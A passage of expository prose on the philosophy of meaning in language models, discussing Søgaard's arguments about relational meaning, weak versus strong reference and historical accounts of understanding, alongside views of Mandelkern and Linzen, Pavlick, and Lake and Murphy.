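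Søgaard suspects that the first two positions differ mostly in vocabulary. Both sides can agree that a model has learned snow is cold and cars are vehicles. One side calls this a pattern in the forms of words and the other calls it a kind of meaning, and no experiment on the vectors would change either side's mind.

Whether the vectors match anything outside the text is a factual question, and experimenters have made progress on it. Søgaard argues that if models learned only relations between words, nobody could have matched vocabularies across languages without a dictionary. But his conclusion depends on how he defines reference. He calls a match with another representation of the world, such as image vectors, weak reference, and a link to the world itself strong reference. The experiments support weak reference, which many of his opponents would not count as reference.

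The dispute over history is also partly factual and partly verbal. Søgaard imagines two models trained on the same sentence, "Benny slams the door". One learns to connect door with slams, and the other connects it with Benny. Their histories are the same, but most people would say that the first model understands more. He concludes that a historical link alone is too low a standard for understanding, because a model that had learned only that full stops precede capital letters would also meet it. He suggests that internal structure may fix the meaning of some words, such as colour words, and that history may fix the meaning of others, such as proper names.

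This doesn't refute Mandelkern and Linzen, who wrote about reference and left other questions about meaning open. A model can say something about Peano and understand very little about him, as Luke does. Much of the argument goes away once we ask separately whether the word refers and what the system can do with it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Ellie Pavlick considers the whole question empirical, to be settled by studying the representations inside models. Such studies should work for questions about structure and ability, but they can't settle whether reference depends on history, since two identical vectors with different histories would look the same.

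Researchers differ just as much in what they mean by "understanding". Søgaard uses "semantic understanding" to mean comprehending, and perhaps producing, texts in their linguistic context, leaving out the situation in which people use them. For him, having relational meaning is the same as having a world model, which is a broad network of concepts whose connections people can interpret. He says this network could be the vector space of a neural network, or WordNet, a hand-built database of which English words are synonyms and which name kinds of other things. By that standard, word2vec and a well-organised thesaurus both have a good claim to relational meaning. Lake and Murphy would say that neither can use words to make a request, such as asking for a butter knife.
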